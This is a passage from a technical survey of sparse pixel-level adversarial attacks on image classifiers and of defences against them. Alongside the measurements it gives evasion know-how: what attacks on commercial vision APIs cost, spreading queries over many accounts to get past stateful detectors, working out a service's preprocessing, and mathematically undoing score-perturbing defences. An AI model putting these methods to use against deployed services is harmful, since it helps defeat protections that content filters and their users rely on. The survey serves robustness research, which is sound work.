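Some classifier owners may care only about attacks by outsiders. For them, running Sparse-RS with 10,000 queries gives a fair idea of what one existing attack could achieve against an exposed service. What outsiders can achieve is a narrower question than how robust the classifier is, and the answer may change when someone publishes a better score-only attack.

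Even the owners of some classifiers can't easily get gradients. Two classifiers of handwritten digits, ABS and Binary ABS, run 50 steps of optimisation for each prediction and repeat this 1,000 times, so computing gradients through the whole process takes too much computation. Under an earlier black-box attack that changed 12 pixels, they were wrong on 31% and 23% of test images. With Sparse-RS, Croce and colleagues raised those figures to 55% and 51%, though they tested only 100 images. For models like these, a score-only attack may be the best test available.

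### Why a failed attack doesn't prove safety

Anyone with access to the classifier can easily verify a successful attack by counting the changed pixels, checking that their colours are valid and confirming that the classifier gives the wrong answer. A failed attack, however, shows only that one search found nothing. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for defences, since one working attack is enough to break a defence, but establishing one requires showing that no attack can work.

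Robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound. A lower bound requires a mathematical guarantee that no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer. For any fixed set of test images and permitted changes,

guaranteed accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, note that such guarantees are hard to obtain for larger networks or larger changes. Most published figures for sparse robustness are upper bounds reported without a useful lower bound.

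Poor attack settings can make the upper bound on robust accuracy much too high. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that some defences looked robust because their designers had run attacks badly, for example with too few iterations, and that ensembles may have subtler failures of their own. Running an attack for longer often lowers the bound further. An earlier version of GRS left sTRADES with a robust accuracy of 58.0% after 10,000 steps and 55.3% after 23,000.

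Zhong and Liu report a much larger gap. They trained a network on a 100-class part of ImageNet to resist scattered pixel changes. Its robust accuracy against the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble was 61.2% with 200 changed pixels, but fell to 10.0% against a version of the ensemble that places two patches of 10 by 10 pixels.

Two such patches cover at most 200 pixels, so the first test already permitted every change made in the second. The network's true robust accuracy against 200 changed pixels is therefore at most 10.0% on those images, and the figure of 61.2% was at least 51 points too high. The first search probably missed these changes because it chose pixels individually, and 200 pixels chosen that way are very unlikely to form two solid blocks. The patch version of Sparse-RS uses only scores and still lowered robust accuracy to 27.8% by itself, so the restriction to scores was not the obstacle.

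The same thing happened on a smaller scale with sTRADES. Sparse-AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 61.7% with 20 scattered pixels, but to 46.7% with two 3-by-3 patches, which change at most 18 pixels. The 58.0% GRS found for it is therefore almost certainly too high as well.

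## Whether thousands of queries are affordable, unnoticed and exact

A hosted service charges an outside attacker for queries, may keep a record of them, and may resize or compress each picture before the model receives it. Someone who owns the classifier can run a 10,000-query attack on their own machine without any of these problems. *SoK* gives fees, rate limits and the wish to avoid suspicion as reasons why a real attacker might be able to make only a few queries.

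### What the queries cost

Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists labelling at $1.50 per 1,000 images after the month's first 1,000, which are free, and $1.00 per 1,000 after five million. Google Cloud's *Vision AI* still advertised the free allowance in October 2026. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition* lists a price of $1.00 per 1,000 images for the first million. Oracle charged $0.25 per 1,000 in March 2025.

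Google Cloud also limits each project to 1,800 label detections a minute. One request can contain up to 16 images, but each image counts separately towards this limit. The table leaves out free allowances.

| Queries for one picture | Google | Amazon | Oracle | Shortest time under Google's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.05 | 7 seconds |
| 5,000 | $7.50 | $5.00 | $1.25 | 2 min 47 s |
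| 10,000 | $15.00 | $10.00 | $2.50 | 5 min 33 s |

Most attacks would take longer than this, because each query depends on the answer to the previous one. If each answer took half a second, Sparse-RS would need about 83 minutes for 10,000 queries and would stay below Google's limit. *STROKE* could go faster, since it tries 25 rectangles on the same base image and none depends on the result of another, so all 25 would fit in two requests.

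Untargeted attacks are very cheap at these prices. Sparse-RS needed 171 queries on average to fool a VGG network by changing 150 pixels, which would cost 26 cents at Google's rate. Its median targeted attack on the same network took 4,914 queries, or about $7.40.

An attacker also pays for queries on images where the attack fails. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 at the nominal 2% setting, *STROKE* averaged 7,544 queries per image and succeeded on 43.0% of images, so each success would take about 17,500 queries and cost about $26. On a VGG-16, it averaged 4,417 queries and succeeded on 80.0% of images, so each success would cost about $8.

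When Vo and colleagues tried BruSLeAttack on Google Cloud Vision, it used 15,899 queries in total on ten pictures, which would cost about $24 at the current price.

Price rules out some older methods, such as CornerSearch, which would cost $900 per picture at 600,000 queries each. Bulk attacks are also expensive and slow, since targeted attacks on 10,000 pictures at 5,000 queries each would cost about $52,500 and take at least 19 days under Google's limit. But a customer can ask Google for a higher limit, and each project has its own limit. Google says the limits exist to share capacity fairly and reduce spikes in use, so they probably weren't meant to stop an attack on one picture.

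The fee is therefore hardly an obstacle to attacking a single valuable picture. It is less clear whether the time required is an obstacle. Researchers could settle this by publishing the total time and bill for a live attack, including the pictures on which it failed.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A photograph with 50 bright specks may not look odd to a service that checks each picture in isolation, but comparing it with the previous 2,000 would reveal a suspicious pattern. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed a defence on this principle in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. A stateful system keeps a history of past queries, which an ordinary classifier doesn't need.

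A detector of this kind can work as follows:

1. Store each picture a customer sends, or a compact summary of it.
2. When a new picture arrives, measure how similar it is to the stored ones.
3. Count the close matches.
4. If there are too many, raise an alarm, refuse to answer or suspend the account.

Sparse attacks are unusually easy to catch by comparing queries, because their queries are nearly identical. Suppose the service divides each 224-by-224 picture into 784 tiles of 8 by 8 pixels and computes a hash of each tile, a short code that changes if any pixel in the tile changes. Two queries from an attack with a 50-pixel budget differ in at most 100 pixels, and so in at most 100 tiles, which leaves at least 684 matching hashes. Late in a Sparse-RS attack, a query that swaps two pixels alters at most four positions, so at least 780 tiles match those of the best image so far. Two unrelated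 photographs would share hardly any tiles, apart from areas of plain colour.

A dense attack would escape this simple check because it shifts nearly every pixel slightly, which changes nearly every hash. Blacklight, a detector published in 2022, counters this by rounding the pixel values before hashing overlapping stretches of the image. It compares only a small selection of the hashes, so the service doesn't have to store whole pictures.

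Honest customers also send near-identical pictures, such as the thousands produced by a security camera pointed at an empty car park, so the service has to allow some number of matches. A short attack can finish before reaching that number. The median untargeted Sparse-RS attack on VGG with 150 pixels took 25 queries. A detector with a threshold of 50 matches would miss more than half of those attacks, though it would catch a typical targeted attack after about 1% of the attack's queries.

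An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. If the service compares images only within an account, 200 accounts with 50 queries each could complete a 10,000-query attack without exceeding a limit of 50 matches. Comparing images across all customers would catch this but also produce more false alarms, since many people upload the same popular images.

An attacker can also disguise the queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* itself introduces "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to get past this kind of defence. Only the final image has to respect the pixel budget, so a sparse attacker can tint, shift or crop the whole picture while searching. But tinting the picture also changes its scores. If a tint moves the margin by 0.02, the attacker can't tell whether a swap that should lower it by 0.005 has helped. They would have to repeat measurements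 or accept more mistakes, and then check that the final image works without the tint. In later tests of stateful detectors, including Blacklight, attackers who adapted to the detector often evaded it.

Vo and colleagues sent Google's service about 3,800 near-identical images in their attack on the picture of a reflex camera. The attack still reached its target label, so the service evidently didn't stop it. This is direct evidence about sparse attacks, but it covers one service at one time, and a service could add a detector without announcing it.

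An attack's success rate against a detector means little unless the detector's false-alarm rate is also reported. A good test would mix Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack queries into a log of ordinary customers' traffic, set the detector to wrongly flag, say, one honest customer in 10,000, and count the queries each attack makes before it is first flagged. Researchers would then need to repeat the test with disguised queries.

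### When a flagged query costs more than the others

A photo-sharing site doesn't need to compare pictures to notice someone who keeps uploading forbidden ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that counting all queries equally misses the main cost of attacking such a site. They call a query "flagged" if the classifier puts it in a forbidden category, and write the cost of an attack as

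cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here c₀ is the small cost of every query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged query, which may include account suspension.

Debenedetti and colleagues used platforms' published rules to estimate how much more a flagged query burdens an attacker than an ordinary one. Meta restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while Facebook allowed 1,000 photos in a single album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts for repeated violations. The researchers conclude that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as burdensome, which they call an educated guess because platforms reveal little about their filters.

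They then ran existing label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating the picture's original class as the forbidden one, and found that between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. These attacks all make dense changes, and they make many of their queries near the boundary of the original class, where about half fall on the wrong side.

Score-based attacks that start from the original picture do worse, and Debenedetti and colleagues call them "blatantly non-stealthy". Sparse-RS, for example, starts with a forbidden picture and stops at the first version that the filter accepts, so every query except the last is flagged. If it needed 171 queries, its average on VGG, 170 would be flagged. At seven violations per account, the attacker would need 25 accounts, and even a 25-query attack would need four. The query counts come from an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so these figures are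 only a rough guide to attacking a content filter.

The remedy that Debenedetti and colleagues propose is to approach the boundary from the permitted side. Suppose an attacker has one accepted and one forbidden picture and wants to find where the answer changes along the line between them, to within a thousandth of its length. Halving the interval each time takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. Walking from the accepted end in steps of a thousandth may take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to walk in steps of about 1/32 until the first flag, then go back one step and continue in steps of a thousandth. This takes at most about 63 queries and two flags. (The researchers compare it to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one or two eggs to break.)

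One test compared an ordinary and a stealthier version of the RayS attack on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The detector returned a score from 1 to 5, and scores of 4 and 5 counted as flagged. The ordinary version used 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The stealthier version used 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. Under rules like Meta's, an attacker using it would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

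Stealth required a much larger increase in queries for attacks that limit straight-line distance. The stealthiest version of these attacks cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed hundreds of times as many queries in total.

Sparse attacks could borrow the method. SparseEvo and RLGPA already work from the permitted side, so their queries are flagged only when a restoration goes too far. Restoring smaller groups of pixels should reduce the number of flagged queries but require more queries overall. An attacker with scores could do better, since the forbidden category's score would rise as the picture approached the boundary, and they could stop before crossing it. No one seems to have counted flagged queries for any sparse attack. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report both Q_total and Q_flagged. Reporting both for Sparse-RS, SparseEvo and RLGPA on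 a real content filter would show how much this argument matters for them.

Flagged queries are probably less of a problem for a score-only attacker than one would expect from the numbers. A site that punishes forbidden uploads has no reason to return scores, and Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical system would. The services that do return scores sell moderation to other companies and expect to receive forbidden pictures. The commercial detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested charged the same for every query. An attacker who searches through such a service and uploads only the finished picture to the site risks a single flag there. The risk of repeated flags mainly affects an attacker who has to search on the site itself, using only labels.

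### What happens to a changed pixel before classification

Both routes depend on the changed pixels reaching the model. Many services crop, shrink or compress a picture first, and an attacker who doesn't know this may use queries on changes that never reach the model.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured the effect on dense label-only attacks. They put different preprocessing steps in front of an ImageNet classifier and ran each attack twice, once unaware of the step and once adapted to it. The table gives the average straight-line distance between the original and the successful image for the untargeted attack HopSkipJump, where a smaller distance means a better attack.

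| Step before the classifier | Unaware attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels wide | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, keeping one pixel per block | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The third row results from how nearest-neighbour shrinking works. It keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest, but the unaware attack changes all of them. For the same change per pixel, a picture 4.6 times as wide has a straight-line distance 4.6 times as large, which accounts for the whole difference between 3.6 and 16.5. Running the attack for longer didn't help. In a targeted test, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, well short of what the adapted attack achieved.

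A sparse attack that ignored the resizing would instead waste most of the pixels it changed. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels wide in this way keeps about one pixel in 21, so if an attacker scattered 50 changed pixels at random, only two or three would reach the model. An attacker who knew which pixels survive could put all 50 on those positions.

Other ways of shrinking an image combine several pixels into one. In the simplest bilinear version, each pixel that the model receives is a weighted average of four uploaded ones. An average of values between 0 and 1 can equal 1 only if every value is 1, so the attacker has to colour all four pixels to deliver one pure yellow pixel to the model. Changing 50 pixels in the model's image therefore requires changing 200 in the uploaded one, or more than 1,000 if the service averages over the whole block. Such an attack meets a 50-pixel budget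 in the model's image but exceeds it in the uploaded one. The share of the image that changes is no larger, since 1,000 pixels are about 0.1% of the large image and 50 are about 0.1% of the small one.

An attacker who knows the model's input size can avoid all this by uploading a picture that needs no shrinking. Sitawarin and colleagues show how to find the size with labels alone:

1. Find two pictures that differ by a single step in one pixel but receive different labels. This takes about 40 queries. Both pictures lie so close to the boundary that almost any further change will alter one of their labels.
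2. Guess the preprocessing, for example "bilinear shrinking to 224 pixels".
3. Change both pictures in ways that this preprocessing would remove completely.
4. Submit them. If the guess is right, the labels can't change. If it is wrong, at least one probably will.
5. Repeat with new changes until chance is an unlikely explanation, or move on to the next guess.

Each experiment tested this on ten publicly hosted ImageNet classifiers. Identifying a commonly used size took about 49 queries, a centre crop 52 and a JPEG quality setting 70. When the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, identifying it took 632 queries on average. Those queries cost less than a dollar at Google's price, and the attacker pays only once for any number of pictures. An attacker who receives precise scores could probably use fewer queries, because two uploads that reach the model as the same image should get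 exactly the same scores.

An attacker can also exploit weaknesses in the scaling step and the classifier together, as Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) did with a label-only attack. They report in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* that most defences designed to protect the scaling step didn't work against it.

Compression is harder to plan for than shrinking. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, stores each as a mixture of smooth patterns with rounded strengths, and usually keeps colour at a lower resolution than brightness. A lone yellow pixel on a grey wall would come out paler, with some of its colour spread over its neighbours. The table suggests that an attacker who knows the setting can cope with JPEG on its own, but has more trouble when it is combined with other steps. When Sitawarin and colleagues chained shrinking, cropping and JPEG, their targeted attack reached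 an average distance of 153.7 when adapted to the preprocessing and 283.1 when not. The same attack reached 19.1 on the classifier without preprocessing.

The effect of compression depends on whether it happens during the search or after it. A query attack that runs through the service's own preprocessing gets its scores from the processed picture. Swaps that the preprocessing erases don't lower the loss, so the attack discards them. The search may take longer, but if it succeeds and the service treats the same file the same way each time, that file will keep fooling the service. BruSLeAttack's results on Google Cloud Vision come from this kind of attack.

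Unexpected image processing after the search is more damaging to the attack. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that look at a screenshot and decide where to click. Compressing the finished images to JPEG quality 75, or blurring them slightly, cut the success rate of untargeted attacks on one model from 75% to below 21%. The rate for targeted attacks fell below 5%. The attack hadn't taken either step into account, and *MissClick* cautions that the results don't establish robustness against one that does. JPEG compression also lowered the model's accuracy on unattacked screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%.

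An attacker who searches by querying a moderation service could run into the same problem on a forum that recompresses uploads before checking them. They could apply the same compression to each candidate image during the search if they know or can guess the setting.

Rounding pixel values to whole numbers should harm sparse attacks less than dense ones, because the extreme colours of sparse attacks survive it. Debenedetti and colleagues had to make RayS coarser for the commercial detector, which accepts only whole-number pixel values. The detector was much harder to evade than their other targets, presumably for this reason.

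The measurements of resizing and JPEG come from dense attacks, and *MissClick* isn't a sparse attack on a classifier either. Researchers could test this directly with few resources by running Sparse-RS with 50 pixels on an ordinary ImageNet classifier behind each common resizing method and JPEG setting, once with the step applied during the search and once with it added afterwards. Counting the changed pixels in both the uploaded and the processed picture would make the results comparable with existing work.

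### Changing a scene instead of a file

An attacker who uploads a PNG can set every pixel value exactly, because the format is lossless. Fooling a camera requires changing the scene in front of it, and scattered pixels are a poor way to do that. If a 224-pixel-wide image is printed 20 centimetres wide, each pixel is a square about 0.9 millimetres across, and the attacker would need 50 such specks in the right places and colours. If the camera moved by half a pixel both horizontally and vertically, each speck would fall across four pixels and lose most of its strength. Light, focus and the printer's inks would alter the colours further.

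Larger shapes survive being photographed better, but their success rates still fall sharply. *STROKE* tested its altered pictures by photographing them with a Pixel 7 phone, from a fixed distance of 20 centimetres and without tilting it, and classifying the photographs with a ResNet-50. The attack's success rate dropped from 99% on the digital files to 46% on the photographs. IMPACT, which uses irregular patches, dropped from 85% to 52% under a similar procedure. STROKE did worse than IMPACT on photographs despite doing better on files, perhaps because its rectangles are only a pixel or two wide.

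They describe these experiments as preliminary, and the conditions favored the attacker. The pictures were photographed straight on from a fixed distance, which is much easier than attacking a road sign seen from a moving car. The test also used photographs of finished pictures, which is a smaller step than marking a real object.

The number of queries is also an obstacle outdoors. An attacker can't repaint a sign 5,000 times and photograph each version, so they would have to search on a digital photograph and hope that the result carries over to the real sign. A useful experiment would print scattered pixels, strokes and patches that cover the same area, then photograph each from several distances and angles. The share of digitally successful attacks that still work in these photographs would show how well pixel-attack results apply to cameras. That share is likely to be very small for scattered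 pixels.

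## Whether owners can spoil the scores

A classifier's owner can disrupt an attack without detecting it. Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack keep a candidate only if the returned loss is lower than the best one so far. If the owner alters the scores so that many of these comparisons are wrong, the attack discards useful changes and keeps useless ones. The predicted label can stay the same, so a customer who reads only the label sees no difference.

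### Random noise on the input

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed adding a little random noise to each submitted image, so that the scores no longer belong to exactly that image. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the same idea. When a customer submits x, the service classifies

x + νv

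where v is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve for every channel value and ν sets the strength. With ν = 0.02, a typical value moves by about five steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

Let h be the true change in the loss between two images. Qin and colleagues show that the noise reverses its sign with a probability of at most

2L₀ν√d / |h|

L₀ is the steepest rate at which the loss can change, and d is the number of channel values. The formula suggests that noise hides small improvements much better than large ones. Noise may therefore hinder a sparse attack less at the start, when it swaps many brightly coloured pixels at once, than near the end, when it swaps two. But, as *Dashed Line Defense* objects, the formula gives only an upper limit on the attacker's errors, so it doesn't guarantee any protection.

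Qin and colleagues tested seven attacks, all dense, and let the attacker tune the step size and average repeated answers. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, noise with ν = 0.02 cut the success rate of the Bandit attack from 98% to 46.4%, but that of Square Attack only from 100% to 89.9%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74.9% to 73.0%.

Noise also makes success harder to define. An image close to the boundary may get a wrong label on one query and the right one on the next. An attack that stops at the first wrong label counts it as a success even if noise caused it, and such an error is more likely to turn up over thousands of queries.

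### BruSLeAttack on defended networks

Vo and colleagues ran the two leading sparse attacks against this defence and against adversarial training. They used 500 correctly classified ImageNet images and allowed 5,000 queries per image. The table gives the percentage of images the network still classified correctly, first under Sparse-RS and then under BruSLeAttack.

| Changed pixels | Undefended | l∞ adversarial training | l2 adversarial training | Random noise |
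|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.04%) | 33.6 / 24.0 | 43.8 / 42.2 | 89.8 / 88.4 | 90.8 / 85.0 |
| 40 (0.08%) | 13.2 / 6.8 | 26.8 / 24.4 | 81.2 / 79.2 | 82.2 / 72.6 |
| 60 (0.12%) | 7.6 / 2.6 | 19.0 / 18.4 | 75.8 / 73.8 | 73.6 / 61.0 |
| 80 (0.16%) | 5.2 / 1.0 | 16.6 / 14.8 | 71.4 / 69.2 | 64.8 / 51.4 |
| 100 (0.2%) | 4.6 / 1.0 | 12.2 / 11.8 | 68.4 / 66.4 | 56.8 / 42.6 |

When BruSLeAttack changed 100 pixels, the undefended network classified only 1.0% of the images correctly, while the noisy network classified 42.6% correctly. BruSLeAttack beat Sparse-RS by 14 points on the noisy network, but by at most about two points on the adversarially trained networks. This may be because its memory combines the results of many comparisons, so one false result matters less.

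Adversarial training works differently from altering scores. In each training step, the owner attacks the training images and then adjusts the weights w so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly:

minimise over w the average of max_δ L(f_w(x + δ), y)

Adversarial training, whose inner maximum runs over all permitted changes δ, aims to leave fewer sets of pixels that an attacker can use successfully. Altering the scores instead makes such sets harder to find. An attacker can't undo adversarial training by averaging answers or ignoring the scores.

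Neither network in the table was trained on sparse changes, yet the one trained with an l2 limit resisted them far better, probably because an l2 limit lets a change concentrate in a few pixels. For example, a limit of 3 allows an attack to turn three black pixels white, because each pixel changes by 1 in three colour channels and √(3 × 3) = 3. An l∞ limit of four steps on the 0-to-255 scale keeps every pixel's change too small to see, so attacks during training can't add bright specks.

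The protection lowers accuracy on clean images a lot. The undefended network classifies 76.15% of clean test images correctly, the l∞ network 62.42% and the l2 network 57.9%. The table leaves out this loss because it covers only images that were classified correctly before the attack. Over all test images, the l2 network's 66.4% becomes a robust accuracy of about 38%. The figure for noise is about 32%, assuming that noise barely lowers clean accuracy. With 20 pixels the order reverses, at about 51% for the l2 network and 65% for noise.

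An owner can combine noise with adversarial training. Qin and colleagues added stronger noise (ν = 0.05) to an adversarially trained ImageNet network, which lowered Square Attack's success rate from 84.1% to 61.4% and clean accuracy from 61.6% to 58.15%. They didn't try a sparse attack on the combination.

### Formulas that mislead the search

Noise sometimes changes the label. Sizhe Chen and colleagues avoided this in 2022 with Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which alters the scores after the network has chosen a label. Let L be the top class's lead over the runner-up, measured in logits. The linear version of AAA reports

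2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and τ is the length of each interval, 6 by default. A true lead of 5 appears as 1, and a true lead of 4 appears as 2. An attack that has made real progress from 5 to 4 sees its loss rise and discards the change.

An attacker who knows this can simply keep the candidates that raise the reported loss. AAA's designers therefore proposed a second version, whose formula simplifies to

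L + ατ sin(2πL/τ)

With the default α = 0.7, the reported lead has a local minimum of about 0.2 where the true lead is about 4.3, so an attack that accepts only changes that lower the reported lead gets stuck there.

Two papers describe the same way around the defense. The attacker alternates between lowering its loss and raising it, switching direction whenever progress stops. *Random Logit Scaling* calls this the Pendulum attack. Adding it to Square Attack raised the success rate against the second version of the defense from 45.8% to 81.4% on a CIFAR-10 network, but the average number of queries per successful attack rose from 115 to 2,946.

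*Dashed Line Defense*, published in February 2026, is an attempt to block both directions. It splits L into the start of its interval, b = ⌊L/τ⌋τ, and the remainder, t = L − b. It then reports one of two values:

upper: b + hτ + (1 − h)t

lower: b + hτ − ht

The value the customer gets depends on which of the narrow, alternating bands t falls in. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, suppose a true lead of 5 falls in an upper band and appears as 5.3. The attacker then finds a candidate with a true lead of 4, which falls in a lower band and appears as 0.6. The attack keeps this candidate because the lead seems to have dropped sharply. But a true lead of 3 would appear as either 0.9 or 3.9, both of which look worse than 0.6, so the attack is stuck unless a single change makes the classifier err.

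The paper tested only Square Attack, with 2,500 queries and four rules for accepting candidates. The first is the usual rule, and the second alternates direction. The third accepts a worse candidate half the time, and the fourth (simulated annealing) does so with a probability that shrinks over time. The table shows how many images a WideResNet-50 classified correctly both before and after the attack.

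| Defence | No attack | Usual rule | Most damaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise, ν = 0.01 | 97.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Random noise, ν = 0.02 | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

None of the four rules averages repeated answers, so the rows for noise don't show the worst case.

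They don't show it for Dashed Line Defense either, because an attacker who knows τ and h can reverse its formula. The upper values in an interval always lie above b + hτ and the lower ones below it. In the example, the dividing line is 1.8. A reported 0.6 must be a lower value, so the true remainder is (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4. A reported 5.3 must be an upper value, so the remainder is (5.3 − 1.8)/0.7 = 5. If the service doesn't round its scores, one query reveals the true lead exactly. The paper's argument that attackers can't tell the two branches apart holds only while the settings stay secret. An attacker could probably estimate them by submitting gradually changing images and looking for jumps in the scores.

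The paper also proves a limit on how often an ordinary attack can succeed, for a version that picks the upper value at random with probability p. If the true lead starts at τ or more and no step can change it by as much as ε, the probability of success is at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

With p = 0.5 and τ = 6, that is 0.05% for ε = 0.5 but 50% for ε = 3. Sparse attacks recolour pixels completely and may take large steps, so the guarantee could be weak against them. Even Square Attack fooled the defended network on 27.7% of images under the usual rule, far above the limit for small steps.

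### Random logit scaling

*Random Logit Scaling*, published in July 2026, multiplies all the logits by one random number m, drawn afresh for each query:

z′ = m · z, with m drawn evenly between a and b

The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same, but the gap between two probabilities can vary greatly. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class leads by 2 logits. With m = 0.5, the returned margin is 0.46. If a better candidate cuts the lead to 1.5 but the service draws m = 5, the returned margin is 0.999. The attacker therefore discards the better candidate and keeps comparing new ones against the misleading 0.46.

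On an ImageNet ResNet-50, drawing m between 0.5 and 10 lowered Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 59.6%, and a range of 0.5 to 1,000 lowered it to 48.5%. The tests also covered four other dense attacks and BruSLeAttack, which makes them the broadest comparison of score defences against sparse attacks. The next table gives BruSLeAttack's success rates with up to 10,000 queries. The ImageNet columns come from only 200 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

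| Defence | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | CIFAR-10, 30 pixels | ImageNet, 100 pixels | ImageNet, 300 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 98.4% | 100% | 79.9% | 97.5% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 96.9% | 99.9% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Noise on the logits | 89.0% | 98.3% | 82.8% | 93.0% |
| Noise inside the network | 87.1% | 97.5% | 70.7% | 88.6% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 83.1% | 94.1% | 46.8% | 73.4% |
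| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 54.1% | 79.4% | 37.3% | 60.8% |

Adding noise to the input hardly protected the classifier on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it protected the classifier less than in the tests by Vo and colleagues, where BruSLeAttack succeeded on 57.4% of images when allowed to change 100 pixels. However, the attacks in those tests had half as many queries.

Under the wider scaling range, the successful 300-pixel attacks took only 53 queries on average, probably because one of the first random masks was often enough. Changing the scores cannot prevent this, because the attacker only needs to see the wrong label.

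The formula has a weakness that the paper's adaptive attack doesn't exploit. Scaling multiplies every difference between logits by the same m, so dividing one difference by another removes it:

(z′₁ − z′₂) / (z′₁ − z′₃) = (z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the ratio is 0.5 for every m. It reaches zero exactly when the second class's logit equals the first's, so an attacker could use it as the loss without repeating any queries. The paper assumes that the service returns scaled logits, which makes this easy. If the service returns probabilities instead, the small ones round to zero when m is large, and the attacker would have to repeat the query until a smaller m comes up.

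### Gradient confusion

An owner can also use the network's own gradients to decide how to alter the scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, describes such a method. Let f be the true gap between the top two probabilities and f̃ the gap that the customer sees. The method looks for the altered probabilities ỹ that

minimise ∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x), subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

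The product is smallest when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so changes that lower the true gap raise the visible one. The limit ξ, set to 0.5 in the experiments, keeps the altered probabilities close to the true ones. A final correction keeps the top class the same.

If the angle between the gradients is θ degrees, a random small step gives a misleading comparison with probability about θ/180. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was 25 to 28 degrees, which is far from opposite. About 15% of comparisons would then be wrong, so most would still help the attacker. The proof also subtracts a term that grows with the step size, so it may give no guarantee against the large steps of a sparse attack.

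The measured effect was still strong. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7% and BruSLeAttack's from 79.8% to 38.6%. In the same test, BruSLeAttack reached 51.8% against random logit scaling, 66.8% against AAA's sine version and 82.9% against input noise. Its success rate was higher with input noise than with no defence, perhaps because the noise itself caused some of the errors. The ImageNet tests included only dense attacks.

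The researchers tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet transformer, both based on Square Attack. Plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, compared with 24.0% when averaging ten answers and 30.1% for the Pendulum attack, so both adaptations made the attack worse. This is unsurprising because the defence always gives the same answer for the same image, which makes averaging a waste of queries, and the Pendulum attack targets AAA's waves. Nobody seems to have tested an attack designed for gradient confusion. The defence also adds about 15% to the computing time per query.

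### What averaging costs the attacker

Independent noise shrinks when an attacker repeats a query and averages the answers. If noise shifts each returned margin by about 0.02, the difference between two averages of M answers still has an error of about

0.02 × √(2/M)

To detect an improvement of 0.005 reliably, the attacker needs an error of about 0.0025, which requires averaging M = 128 queries per candidate. A budget of 10,000 queries then covers only 78 candidates. An improvement of 0.1 can be detected without any averaging. The number of queries needed per candidate therefore depends on how much each change moves the scores.

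Qin and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet with a fixed total of 10,000 queries. Square Attack's success rate against noise rose from 64.7% with single queries to 80.0% with five repeats and 82.9% with ten. For NES, which estimates gradients, the rate fell from 23.8% to 21.9%, probably because the attack had fewer steps left.

Random logit scaling withstood averaging better than input noise did. In a CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 steps of Square Attack, averaging ten repeats raised the success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% against scaling between 0.5 and 10, and from 56.8% to 82.7% against input noise with ν = 0.01. With 50 repeats, the success rate against scaling reached 72.2%. A service that compares queries would also easily notice exact repeats.

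Dashed Line Defense avoids randomness because an attacker could repeat a query to a random version until both the upper and the lower value had appeared, and then use the upper one, which rises and falls with the true lead. If the two values are equally likely, this takes three queries on average (the paper's figure is five).

Every published test of averaging described here used a dense attack. A sparse attacker would have to repeat queries for the small swaps late in the attack but could skip the repeats early on, so averaging might require fewer extra queries than these results suggest. Running BruSLeAttack with a number of repeats that grows during the attack would measure the difference.

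### What honest customers lose

Many customers need the scores themselves, so changing the scores can harm these customers even if the label stays the same. A hospital might use the scores to decide which uncertain images to send to a doctor, and a forum might set its own score threshold for violent pictures.

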